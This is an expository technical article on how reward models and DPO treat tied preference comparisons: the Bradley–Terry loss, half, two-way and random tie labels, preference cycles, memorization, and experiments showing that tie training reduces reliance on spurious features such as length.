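# What a Reward Model Learns When Tied Comparisons Are Relabeled as Contradictory Preferences

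## Ties, conflicts between criteria, and labeling a pair both ways

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use it to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is itself trained on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and the reward model learns to score that one higher.

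A comparison can end in a tie because the two responses are equally good, or because one is more helpful and the other is safer. The standard training method has no way to record a tie, so engineers have to convert it into something else. One option is to enter the pair twice, once with each response as the winner. The two entries contradict each other if read as plain statements. Their effect on a reward model depends on how it learns from an ordinary comparison.

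### Learning a score from comparisons

A comparison that carries a single label saying which response is better is a strict pair. In the standard recipe, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and trains the result on strict pairs, usually in a single pass over the data. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

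$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin, and σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

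Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each strict pair, the loss, which training reduces, is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winner and loser. The loss is large when the loser has the higher score and shrinks towards zero as the winner's lead grows. It never reaches zero, so widening the margin of a strict pair always reduces the loss further.

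Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on preference pairs with the same logistic loss. It replaces the reward model's score with the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model, multiplied by a constant (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*).

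The Bradley–Terry formula assigns no probability to a tie. Two responses with identical scores each get a 50% chance of winning. Statisticians have extended the formula to reserve some probability for ties, but the standard loss doesn't use these extensions.

### Where ties come from

The simplest source of ties is equal quality. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the two responses are "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", nobody has a reason to prefer either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) includes a clear example from Atari games, where a program sometimes replaced the human judge and compared the points scored in two short clips. Often neither clip contained any points, and the program labeled them a tie.

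Other ties occur because the difference is too small for the judge to see. Two translations of a sentence may differ in one preposition, and a professional translator would pick the better one where an ordinary reader would have no preference. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 statistical model, as Chen and colleagues recount, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. A coarse rating scale also produces ties between responses that differ slightly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate each response on a five-point scale and then compare the two directly. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some of those preferences may have come from differences in correctness or verbosity, which the annotators also rated, rather than helpfulness.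 Still, a pipeline that derived its ties from equal helpfulness ratings would have labeled many pairs as tied that people could tell apart.

The remaining source is a conflict between criteria, the dimensions on which a judge compares responses. Suppose someone asks how to get a wasp nest out of an attic. One response gives full instructions for using an insecticide, and another recommends calling a pest controller. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so a judge who cares about both may decline to choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of speed against safety in autonomous driving, and argues that a judge who abstains in such a case is expressing a real conflict and has not failed at the task.

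Combining judgments can also produce a tie that no judge declared. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators no "equally good" option, to discourage noncommittal answers. They then averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number. If two annotators slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second, the result rounded to zero. This happened for 22% of the samples. Conflicts between criteria can produce ties in the same way, when each criterion favors one of the responses but the combined score favors neither.

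### Dominance, incomparability and cycles

A small invented example fixes the terms for such conflicts. Suppose four responses to the wasp question have the following scores out of ten.

| Response | Content | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full insecticide instructions with a short warning | 8 | 4 |
| B | Outline of the steps, with advice on protective clothing | 6 | 5 |
| C | Advice to call a pest controller, and what to expect | 4 | 6 |
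| D | A slightly muddled version of A without the warning | 7 | 3 |

One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the table, the only case of dominance is A over D, because A is both more helpful and safer. In each of the other five pairs, one response is more helpful and the other is safer, so the two are incomparable.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and D, it also holds between A and D. Dominance and having the same score are both transitive. Incomparability is not transitive, because A can dominate D even when B is incomparable to both.

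A cycle is a chain of preferences through three or more responses that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Dominance alone never creates a cycle, but a seemingly reasonable rule for settling conflicts can. One such rule picks the safer response if the safety scores differ by two points or more, and otherwise picks the more helpful one. Suppose A beats B because their safety scores differ by only one point and A is more helpful, and B beats C for the same reason. C then beats A because it is two points safer. No set of reward scores can reproduce this cycle, since $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$ would make $r_A$ larger than itself. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard case that the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit.

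### What pipelines do with a tie

For a tied pair of responses A and B, a training set can end up with any of the following.

| Treatment | What the training set holds |
|---|---|
| Discard | Nothing |
| Half label | One entry, with a target probability of 0.5 that A wins |
| Two-way labels | Two entries, A over B and B over A |
| Random label | One entry, with a fair coin choosing the winner |
| One label per criterion | For example, A over B for helpfulness and B over A for safety |

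Discarding tied or nearly tied pairs is common. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who dropped pairs with similar responses before running DPO, and those of Alibaba's Qwen2, who sampled several responses and kept only the most and least preferred as a pair. Wang and colleagues likewise removed the 22% of samples that had averaged out to zero, reasoning that low-confidence labels might add noise. Discarding these pairs wastes judgments that somebody paid for and loses the information that the two responses are about the same.

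The half label goes back at least to the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, which trained game-playing agents and simulated robots from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. The judge could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not be compared. Each usable answer went into the database as a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, and the loss for that comparison was

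$$-\mu(1)\log P(1 \succ 2) - \mu(2)\log P(2 \succ 1).$$

A clear preference put all the weight on one clip. "Equally good" split the weight evenly between the two, which is the half label. If the judge could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the database. This early method therefore distinguished equality from incomparability, but it did not record whether the judge was confused by the clips or torn between two goals. According to a footnote about the Atari program, ties still carry significant information for the reward model as long as they are not too common.

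Four years later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the half label in training *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a web browser. They fitted its reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and treated ties as "soft 50% labels". Their interface collected notes on particular aspects of each answer, but only the overall verdict (better, worse or equally good) went into training. Christiano and colleagues had distinguished "equally good" from "cannot compare", but this verdict had no separate value for the latter. An annotator who found one answer more accurate and the other more coherent could therefore enter "equally good", and the pair would get the same half label as two answers of identical quality.

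The half label remains in use. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds a "neutral tie loss" to the ordinary one, for pairs that differ only in features that should not matter. It is the average of the two strict losses, one for each order:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(r_A - r_B) + \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)\right].$$

This form shows that a half label is the same as two-way labels at half weight. The practical difference is that a half label needs a loss that accepts a probability as its target, while two-way labels are two ordinary strict pairs that an unmodified training program can use.

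Random labels have the same convenience and add only one entry per tie. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) constructs ties as pairs of equal quality that differ in some irrelevant feature, and draws the winner of each at random. It warns that always labeling ties in the same direction would introduce its own bias. A post about that work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), groups random and two-way labels as "balanced labels" and stresses that neither requires any change to the loss function. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026), combines the two. It stores each tie as a packet holding both orders, analyzes it with the averaged loss, and samples one of the two orders for the actual training. A single randomly labeled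 tie is indistinguishable from a strict pair, so the labels balance out only over many ties.

A training set can also contain contradictory labels unintentionally. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports an experiment in which one language model was trained simultaneously on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference data. The harmlessness labels favor short refusals when a request is inappropriate, while the helpfulness labels favor detailed answers. The two sets conflict over which kind of response is better, but they need not contain the same pairs. If a pipeline instead labels each pair separately for each criterion and puts all the labels in one training set, a pair will appear with opposite winners when the criteria favor different responses. The data for that pair looks the same as if it had been deliberately labeled both ways,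 although each label is a sincere answer to a different question.

Developers can avoid this by ranking the criteria beforehand. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses such a rule as a baseline. The helpfulness label decides the winner if both responses are harmless, and the harmlessness label decides if only one is. Each pair then has one winner, and the same rule applies to every prompt.

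### When opposite labels become inconsistent

A single pair labeled both ways is not a preference cycle, because equal scores for A and B fit both labels. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each response a 50% chance of winning, which matches the data, where each wins half the time. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) take the same view in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* when they check AI judges for consistency. They draw a preference as an arrow between two competitors and a tie as two opposite arrows, count the closed loops, and subtract those made entirely of ties. Strict preferences can form a cycle without any ties, as those among A, B and C did under the two-point rule, but any intransitivity that two-way labels add must come from how the tied pairs combine with other comparisons.

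Loops that mix ties with a strict preference stay in their count, and the wasp example contains one. Suppose a pipeline labels A against B both ways, because neither dominates, and does the same for B against D. It enters A against D once, with A as the winner. The first tie calls for $r_A = r_B$ and the second for $r_B = r_D$, which together make A and D equal, while the strict pair calls for A to be ahead. Margins add up along a chain:

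$$r_A - r_D = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_D).$$

So if both tied margins are zero, the third must be zero too. Each of the three judgments is correct by the scores in the table, but no single set of reward scores is consistent with all three.

A reward model gives each response a single score, and scores always have a consistent order, so the misfit must appear as error on at least one pair. Where the error falls depends on which scores minimize the total loss when the training set mixes strict pairs with tied pairs labeled both ways or at random. Do the tied responses still get equal scores? If a response like A beats one like D on every criterion, how much of its lead does it lose?

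## What the training loss does with a pair labeled both ways

Two tied responses end up with equal scores if they have no connection to anything else in the training data. The shape of the logistic loss explains why, and also explains what happens when other comparisons disagree with the tie.

### The loss on a single tie

Write $d$ for the margin $r_A - r_B$. The label "A wins" costs $-\log\sigma(d) = \log(1+e^{-d})$, and the label "B wins" costs $\log(1+e^{d})$. Both can be rewritten using $\cosh x = (e^x+e^{-x})/2$, a U-shaped function with its lowest point at $x=0$:

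$$\log(1+e^{-d}) = \log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{d}{2}\big) - \tfrac{d}{2}, \qquad \log(1+e^{d}) = \log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{d}{2}\big) + \tfrac{d}{2}.$$

The two costs share a symmetric part and differ only in the sign of $d/2$. A half label averages them, so the $d/2$ terms cancel:

$$L_{\text{tie}}(d) = \log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{d}{2}\big).$$

The minimum loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693, at $d=0$, where the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

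| Margin $d$ | Cost of "A wins" | Cost of "B wins" | Average | Pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.813 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 1.127 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 2.018 | 0.482 |

The last column is the gradient, $\tfrac12\tanh(d/2)$, which averages the opposing pushes from the two labels. Each label pushes the margin with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, which Moya and colleagues write as a weight of one minus σ of the winner's margin. At $d=2$ the model gives A an 88% chance of winning, so the label "A wins" pushes the margin up with a force of 0.12, while "B wins" pushes it down with a force of 0.88. The average is a downward push of 0.38. At any nonzero margin, the label with the lower predicted probability pushes harder, so the margin shrinks toward zero, where the pushes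 are equal.

When the margin $d$ is near zero, the loss is close to $\log 2 + d^2/8$. Its curvature there is ¼, so the pull back toward zero grows in proportion to the margin. For large margins the pull levels off at ½. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues derive the same gradient for DPO and point out that a tie doesn't change the model if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. Advocates of tie training use this pull to reduce a model's reliance on features that shouldn't affect the score.

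No finite margin minimizes the loss on a strict pair, because a wider margin always lowers it. A target probability below 1 creates a finite best margin, which is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, for a target of 0.9. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a reward model trained with ordinary labels on only the strongest preferences quickly reached a loss near zero and learned surface patterns. Softened targets kept the loss above zero and improved performance. Those targets still favored one response, so the result is not evidence about ties, but the same mechanism limits the margin.

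### Half, two-way and random labels compared

Using both labels at full weight doubles the minimum loss to $2\log 2$, the gradient to $\tanh(d/2)$ and the curvature to ½. The best margin for an isolated tie is still zero, but the tie now counts as two comparisons. If a training set has 900 strict pairs and 100 ties, the ties make up 10% of the judgments but 200 of the 1,100 entries, or 18%. Giving each of a tie's two entries half weight removes the doubling. Statisticians who rank players have the same choice. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) reports that a tie is commonly counted as a win for both sides and occasionally as half a win for each. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) calls the half-win the simplest treatment.

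A random label has the same loss as a half label on average over the coin flip. But at a margin of zero, a half label gives a gradient of zero, while a random label gives a gradient of size ½ that pushes the margin towards whichever response won the flip. These pushes cancel only across many ties. Among 100 ties in which one response is longer, the longer one will usually win between 40 and 60 flips, and any imbalance looks like a weak preference about length. As the number of ties grows, the imbalance shrinks as a share of the total.

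*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) provides some evidence on how noise of this kind averages out. Its experiment used noisy labels that were drawn once and kept fixed throughout training, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless counterparts. The relationship predicted by the theory still appeared, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's explanation is that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors cancel.

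Cancellation also assumes that the model generalizes across ties. A large network can instead memorize an individual pair and raise the score of whichever response the coin flip labeled the winner. If training goes over the data several times with the same labels, the loss on that entry can fall towards zero, and the model learns a strict preference that nobody expressed. Labeling the pair both ways prevents this because the model scores each response separately, without information about which one an entry lists as the winner, so it cannot fit both entries by memorizing them. Flipping the coin again on every pass would also help, since the labels for each pair would balance over time.

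Reward models do memorize their training data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model was trained on the same data a second time. The developers therefore used different data in each of two training stages, first about 4 million lower-quality samples and then about 350,000 better ones. Among the carefully checked pairs in the second stage, strict preferences had a target of 0.999 and ties had a target of 0.5, so this is also a recent example of half labels in a commercial model.

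In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models for three passes on two sets of human preferences. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass, which they take as a sign that the model had memorized every sample. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was highest after one pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on the other.

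Their data contained no ties, but one finding suggests that arbitrary labels may be harder to memorize than others. They measured memorization by comparing how well a model predicted a pair's label when it had trained on that pair and when it hadn't. Memorization occurred mostly in pairs with a large gap in the users' ratings. In one dataset, the model's predictions were middling for pairs about controversial political topics, where users might well choose differently, even when it had trained on those pairs. They treat that pattern as tentative.

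Random labels do some damage, but a model can still learn from the rest. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for five passes scored 84.3% on a standard reward-model benchmark with clean labels and 75.7% when half of the labels were arbitrary. With all labels arbitrary, it scored 53.2%, close to chance. The arbitrary labels replaced real preferences, so the drop combines the harm from noise with the loss of good data. Labeling ties at random causes no such loss, because a tie has no preference to replace.

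None of these experiments compared random labels with two-way labels on the same ties, so they don't show which works better. The choice probably makes little difference in a single pass over the data, but half labels or two-way labels look safer than random labels over several passes.

### The wins that the scores must match

Ties rarely stand alone. The same response may have been compared with others, and then all the comparisons pull on its score at once. The split into a symmetric part and a $d/2$ part shows how they combine. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and let $w_i$ and $l_i$ be the wins and losses of response $i$, with a tie counting as half of each. The total loss is

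$$L = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\log\!\Big(2\cosh\frac{r_i-r_j}{2}\Big) - \frac12\sum_i (w_i-l_i)\,r_i.$$

The labels appear only in the last term, and only as each response's wins minus its losses. If every score can move independently of the others, the loss is lowest where its slope with respect to each $r_i$ is zero, and that gives

$$w_i = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts for response $i$. So the fitted scores reproduce every response's total wins, but not necessarily the result of any particular pair. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) calls this the retrodictive criterion. *To stay discovered* (2018) starts from this criterion and shows that among all tables of win probabilities with the same totals, the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one that requires the fewest assumptions, has the Bradley–Terry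 form.

A tie pulls two scores together, but it makes them equal only if the other comparisons are consistent with equal scores. Suppose X beats Z in three of four comparisons, Y beats Z in one of four, and X and Y tie the only time they meet. Without the tie, the fitted scores would put X ahead of Y by 2.20. With the tie as a half label, X has 3.5 wins, and the scores that match all the win totals put X ahead by 1.44. The model then predicts that X would beat Y 81% of the time, despite the tie. Two-way labels at full weight reduce the margin further, to 1.06.

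This is a reasonable way to treat a draw in sport, where one result is weak evidence about two players with long records. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, half-wins can work well for estimating strengths, as opposed to probabilities. For a reward model, the same behavior can be a problem. If several judges carefully decided on the tie, the 81% is wrong, and only more weight on that comparison would correct it.

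Ties also keep scores finite. Fang and colleagues explain that the score of a competitor that wins every comparison grows without limit. They credit Ford in 1957 with the result that a unique finite solution exists only if, however the competitors are divided into two groups, each group contains someone who has beaten a member of the other. A tie labeled both ways supplies a win in each direction. If X beats Y once and nothing else is known, the best-fitting margin is infinite. Adding a tie that counts as half a win for each gives X 1.5 wins out of 2 and a margin of 1.10. If the tie is instead given a random label, the margin is finite only when that label favors Y.

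A neural network's scores can't move independently because they all depend on the same parameters. At the minimum of the loss, the observed and predicted totals therefore match for each parameter instead of each response. For example, if the score includes a weight on length, the winners' total lead in length over the losers must equal the total lead that the model predicts. A tie adds nothing to the observed total. Training that stops after a single pass will meet these conditions only roughly.

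### Why no score can hold a cycle

Margins add up along a chain, so they sum to zero around any closed loop. A preference cycle would need every margin in the loop to be positive, which is impossible. A reward model that gives each response one number therefore can't learn an intransitive preference from two-way labels, and neither a larger network nor different labels would change this.

The constraint also excludes some preferences that contain no cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both margins are 1, so A must lead C by 2 and beat it 88% of the time. The model couldn't fit judges who preferred A to C only 73% of the time, even though their preferences would be transitive. Fang and colleagues describe the restriction in terms of free parameters. For ten responses, the Bradley–Terry model has nine free parameters to describe 45 pairwise probabilities.

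*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of a Condorcet cycle (a cycle in majority preferences) approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A training set with only two responses per prompt can't contain a cycle within any prompt, so the inconsistency has to come from features shared by responses to different prompts.

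In a cycle of three responses, each response has one win and one loss, so the label term in the total loss is zero. Whatever the scores are, the rest of the loss equals the loss for three ties labeled one half. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish a group of judges whose preferences form a cycle from a group who find all three responses equally good, and in both cases the best fit gives the three the same score.

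When the preferences in a cycle differ in strength, a ranking remains after the circular part is removed. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) splits a set of pairwise differences into a part that comes from a global ranking, a part that circulates around triangles of comparisons, and a "harmonic" part that circulates around longer loops. Suppose A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and C leads A by 0.5. The leads add up to 2.5 around the triangle, and the least-squares fit attributes a third of that, about 0.83, to circulation on each side. The remaining ranking puts A ahead of B by 0.17, B ahead of C by 0.17, and A ahead of C by 0.33, which reverses the direct judgment that C was better than A. The logistic loss divides the disagreement a little differently, but fitting with it also produces only a ranking.

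The circulating part has no effect on the final scores beyond this. It stays in the training loss as error that more data won't remove and that is easy to mistake for noisy labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) simulated several types of annotator, each following a logistic model with its own scores. Their pooled answers still produced probabilities that no Bradley–Terry model fits, and the paper analyzes the resulting excess loss for both DPO and explicit reward models. Keeping the circulating part requires a different kind of model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves, under two assumptions, that any preference function divides uniquely into a transitive and a cyclic component, and proposes a model with a separate term for each.

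### What a target of 0.5 leaves out

A single tied pair loses information before any of this happens. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't get to see, such as who the judge was or which criterion they applied. In their formula, a judgment counts as 1 if the first response is better in that context, 0 if it is worse and ½ if the two are equal. The probability that the model learns from is the average over all contexts. (They also prove that the fitted scores then rank responses by Borda score.)

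The average of 100 judgments of one pair is 0.5 if every judge finds the responses equally good. It is also 0.5 if 50 judges strongly prefer the first and 50 strongly prefer the second, or if all the judges agree that the first is more helpful and the second is safer, but half are asked about helpfulness and half about safety. In all three cases, the average loss per judgment is $\log(2\cosh(d/2))$, with the same minimum and the same gradient. The labels don't record the strength of a preference either, because a slight preference and a matter of life and death both count as 1.

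The two ways of saying "Canberra" and the two answers about the wasp nest therefore both train the model to score the two responses in each pair equally. Equal scores are right for the Canberra pair, but for the wasp nest pair they imply a specific trade-off between safety and helpfulness that perhaps no judge made. A developer who wants the model to treat the two pairs differently has to record the difference somewhere other than in the target probability.

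## The case for opposite labels as training in indifference

The two "Canberra" answers should get equal scores. The strongest argument for labeling such pairs both ways is that it also improves how the model scores other responses. Strict pairs can teach a reward model to favor length or flattery, because these often accompany good answers. A tie between a long answer and an equally good short one counteracts this by teaching the model not to reward length alone. Moya and colleagues use the term "tie training" for adding such pairs to the ordinary preference data.

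### How a spurious feature gains weight

The analysis represents each response as a list of features and its score as a weighted sum of them. Causal features, such as accuracy, determine how good the response is. Spurious features are correlated with preferred responses in the training data but don't make them better. The analysis assumes that changing only a response's spurious features wouldn't change people's preferences, so an ideal reward model would give every spurious feature a weight of zero.

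Each strict pair pushes the weights in the direction of the winner's features minus the loser's. The force of the push, one minus σ of the margin, is about $\tfrac12-\tfrac d4$ when the margin $d$ is small. The weights settle where these pushes average to zero:

$$\Sigma\,w = 2\mu.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, μ is the winners' average lead on each feature, and Σ is the matrix of average products of the feature differences. The same equation holds for DPO with 2/β in place of 2, where the constant β multiplies the log-probability ratio.

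An example with two features shows what this implies. Let helpfulness be causal and length spurious, with both scaled so that their squared differences average 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. The weight on length is then

$$w_{\text{length}} = \frac{2\,(\mu_{\text{length}}-\rho\,\mu_{\text{help}})}{1-\rho^2},$$

and the weight on helpfulness follows by swapping the two features. In the table below, the winners' average lead in helpfulness is always 0.3.

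| Winners' average lead in length | ρ | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |

The first row is an example of what the paper calls mean spurious bias. Winners are longer on average, so length helps predict the winner and gains weight from the first training step.

The second row shows correlation leakage. Winners are not longer than losers on average, but length still gets a weight, this time a negative one. Longer responses in this data tend to be more helpful, so a model that rewards helpfulness would overpredict how often they win, and a penalty on length corrects this. Both effects are present in the last two rows, where they cancel partly in one and completely in the other.

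### Why more strict pairs may not help

Moya and colleagues prove that, for small margins, either effect leaves spurious features with some weight unless the two cancel exactly. Collecting more pairs from the same source improves the estimates of μ and Σ but doesn't change their true values. The paper therefore splits the model's shortfall after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the data grows, and an error from the shift in conditions, which doesn't.

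The second error matters only if the relationship between the spurious feature and quality changes. If longer answers are still better, a weight on length does little harm. If length stops tracking quality, the weight adds noise to the scores, and if the relationship reverses, the weight favors the worse answer. Reinforcement learning makes such a change likely because it searches for the responses that score highest, and padding an answer is easier than improving it.

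The exception for exact cancellation does apply, however, when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, which is the standard assumption behind reward models. For example, if the judge gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and length no weight, winners lead by 0.3 in helpfulness and 0.15 in length, as in the last row of the table, and training recovers the judge's weights exactly. Under this assumption, enough strict pairs would be sufficient. Moya and colleagues simulated a judge of this kind with correlated features. The spurious weight rose early in training and then drifted down, but it was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps.

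The claim that more data can't help therefore depends on some departure from this ideal. For example, the strict pairs may never separate the two kinds of feature. In a small reward-learning simulation in the paper, every strict comparison that differed in the spurious feature differed by the same amount in one causal feature, so no number of such comparisons could show which of the two mattered.

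Limits on training can have a similar effect, because a model whose weights can't grow freely spreads them over correlated features. Another simulation in the paper capped the total size of the weights. The model's accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed just below chance as the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, even though the judge used only causal features.

Third, the model may detect a spurious feature more reliably than a causal one. This is probably common, since length is much easier to detect than factual accuracy.

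### How ties reduce the weight

If two tied responses have the same causal features, the margin between them comes entirely from their spurious difference δ, so it equals $w_s\cdot\delta$, where $w_s$ is the list of spurious weights. Near zero, the tie loss is then approximately

$$\log 2 + \frac{(w_s\cdot\delta)^2}{8}.$$

This is a quadratic penalty on the spurious weights. Moya and colleagues say that ties add curvature only in spurious directions, meaning that the causal weights don't appear in the penalty. Random labels produce the same penalty on average, and with them the winners and losers of ties have the same average value on every feature.

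Now suppose that a share α of the training pairs are strict and the rest are ties. Let λ be the average squared difference in length among strict pairs and σ² the average among ties. If length is uncorrelated with helpfulness, strict pairs alone give $\lambda w = 2\mu$. Adding the ties changes this to

$$\big[\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2\big]\,w = 2\alpha\mu,$$

so the fraction of the original weight that remains is

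$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

With 75% strict pairs and a variance ratio σ²/λ of 5, the fraction of the weight that remains is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 0.375. With 90% strict pairs it is 0.64, and with 50% it is 0.17. How much the tied responses differ matters as much as the number of ties. If they differ in length no more than strict pairs do, a training set with 25% ties leaves 75% of the weight.

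When the two features are correlated, the reduction is larger. At ρ = 0.5, the mixture that left 0.375 leaves 0.31, so the formula gives an upper limit. With several spurious features, the limit requires also assuming that the ties don't indirectly strengthen the pull towards those features. Ties have no direct effect on a feature in which the tied responses never differ.

The causal weights also improve as a side effect. In the third row of the table, adding the ties lowers the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.04 and raises the weight on helpfulness from 0.53 to 0.58, close to the 0.60 it would have without length in the model. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with ten features. As they added ties, the gap between the fitted causal weights and those of a model given only causal features shrank to about a fifth of its original size.

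Real ties are rarely exact. If tied responses differ slightly in causal features, the ties penalize the causal weights too. Let τ² be the average squared causal difference among ties, on a scale where the average for strict pairs is 1. In the uncorrelated case, the causal weight is divided by $1+(1-\alpha)\tau^2/\alpha$. With 25% ties and τ² = 0.1, the weight shrinks by about 3%.

A developer could avoid even this small loss by examining near-ties closely and recording which response is slightly better. If the slightly better response is the longer one about half the time, these labels also reduce the weight on length, and they provide some information about quality. But a judge's biases matter most in close calls. When Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred one of two responses they had rated equally helpful, verbosity may have been part of the reason. If slight winners tend to be longer,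 training on them can raise the weight on length. Random or two-way labels remove that risk, cost less to collect, and lose little information because the real difference is small.

### Experiments

The first experiments used linear models that matched the theory, with five causal and five spurious features, 8,000 training samples and a variance ratio of 5. As Moya and colleagues lowered the share of strict pairs from 100% to 50%, the spurious weights shrank by about as much as the formula predicts. The predictions also held for near-ties with a small causal difference.

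The second experiment trained a small neural network to score items by a hidden quality. Each item had causal features, which measured quality with noise, and spurious features, which also tracked it. One spurious feature, the shortcut, tracked quality much more closely than any causal feature did. A fixed random network mixed all the features together before they reached the model, so the inputs didn't directly show which features were causal.

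With only strict pairs in the training data, accuracy was about 0.25 on an adversarial test that reversed the spurious correlation, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on that test rose to about 0.7, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs held steady. Ties substantially reduced the reliance on spurious features but didn't remove it. Accuracy was still higher when those features pointed to the better item than when they pointed to the worse one, but the gap fell from about 0.7 to 0.45. Ties made little difference when the training set was small.

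The third experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with DPO on 5,000 strict pairs. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which was better for the user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Street number, building age, lobby size and four other details did not affect the right answer but correlated almost perfectly with hotel quality in the training data.

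The researchers then added ties until they made up 30% of the training set. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, and the researchers picked the winner by coin flip. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the best possible values on every spurious detail and the other had the worst. In "uninformative" ties, the spurious details followed quality, so two similar hotels had similar details.

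| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy in the adversarial test by 22.5 points without lowering it in the ordinary test. In separate runs that varied the share of ties, even 10% ties gave a gain of 11.4 points.

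Adding ties also gave the models more training data. This doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit, because informative ties did nearly ten points better in the adversarial test than the same number of uninformative ties. But uninformative ties still produced more than half of the adversarial gain, and almost all of the gain when the correlation was removed. Moya and colleagues attribute the effect of uninformative ties to weak regularization, a general restraint on the model. Part of the benefit in this experiment therefore doesn't seem to depend on a strong contrast in spurious features.

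The main limitation is that all of these experiments used synthetic data, in which the researchers decided what counted as quality and which features were spurious. The correlation in the hotel data was 0.99, which is likely stronger than in most real preference data. The hotel model also chose between options described in its prompt, whereas a reward model usually scores complete responses. The experiments show that the mechanism works outside linear models, but they don't measure how much it would reduce flattery or padding in a commercial system.

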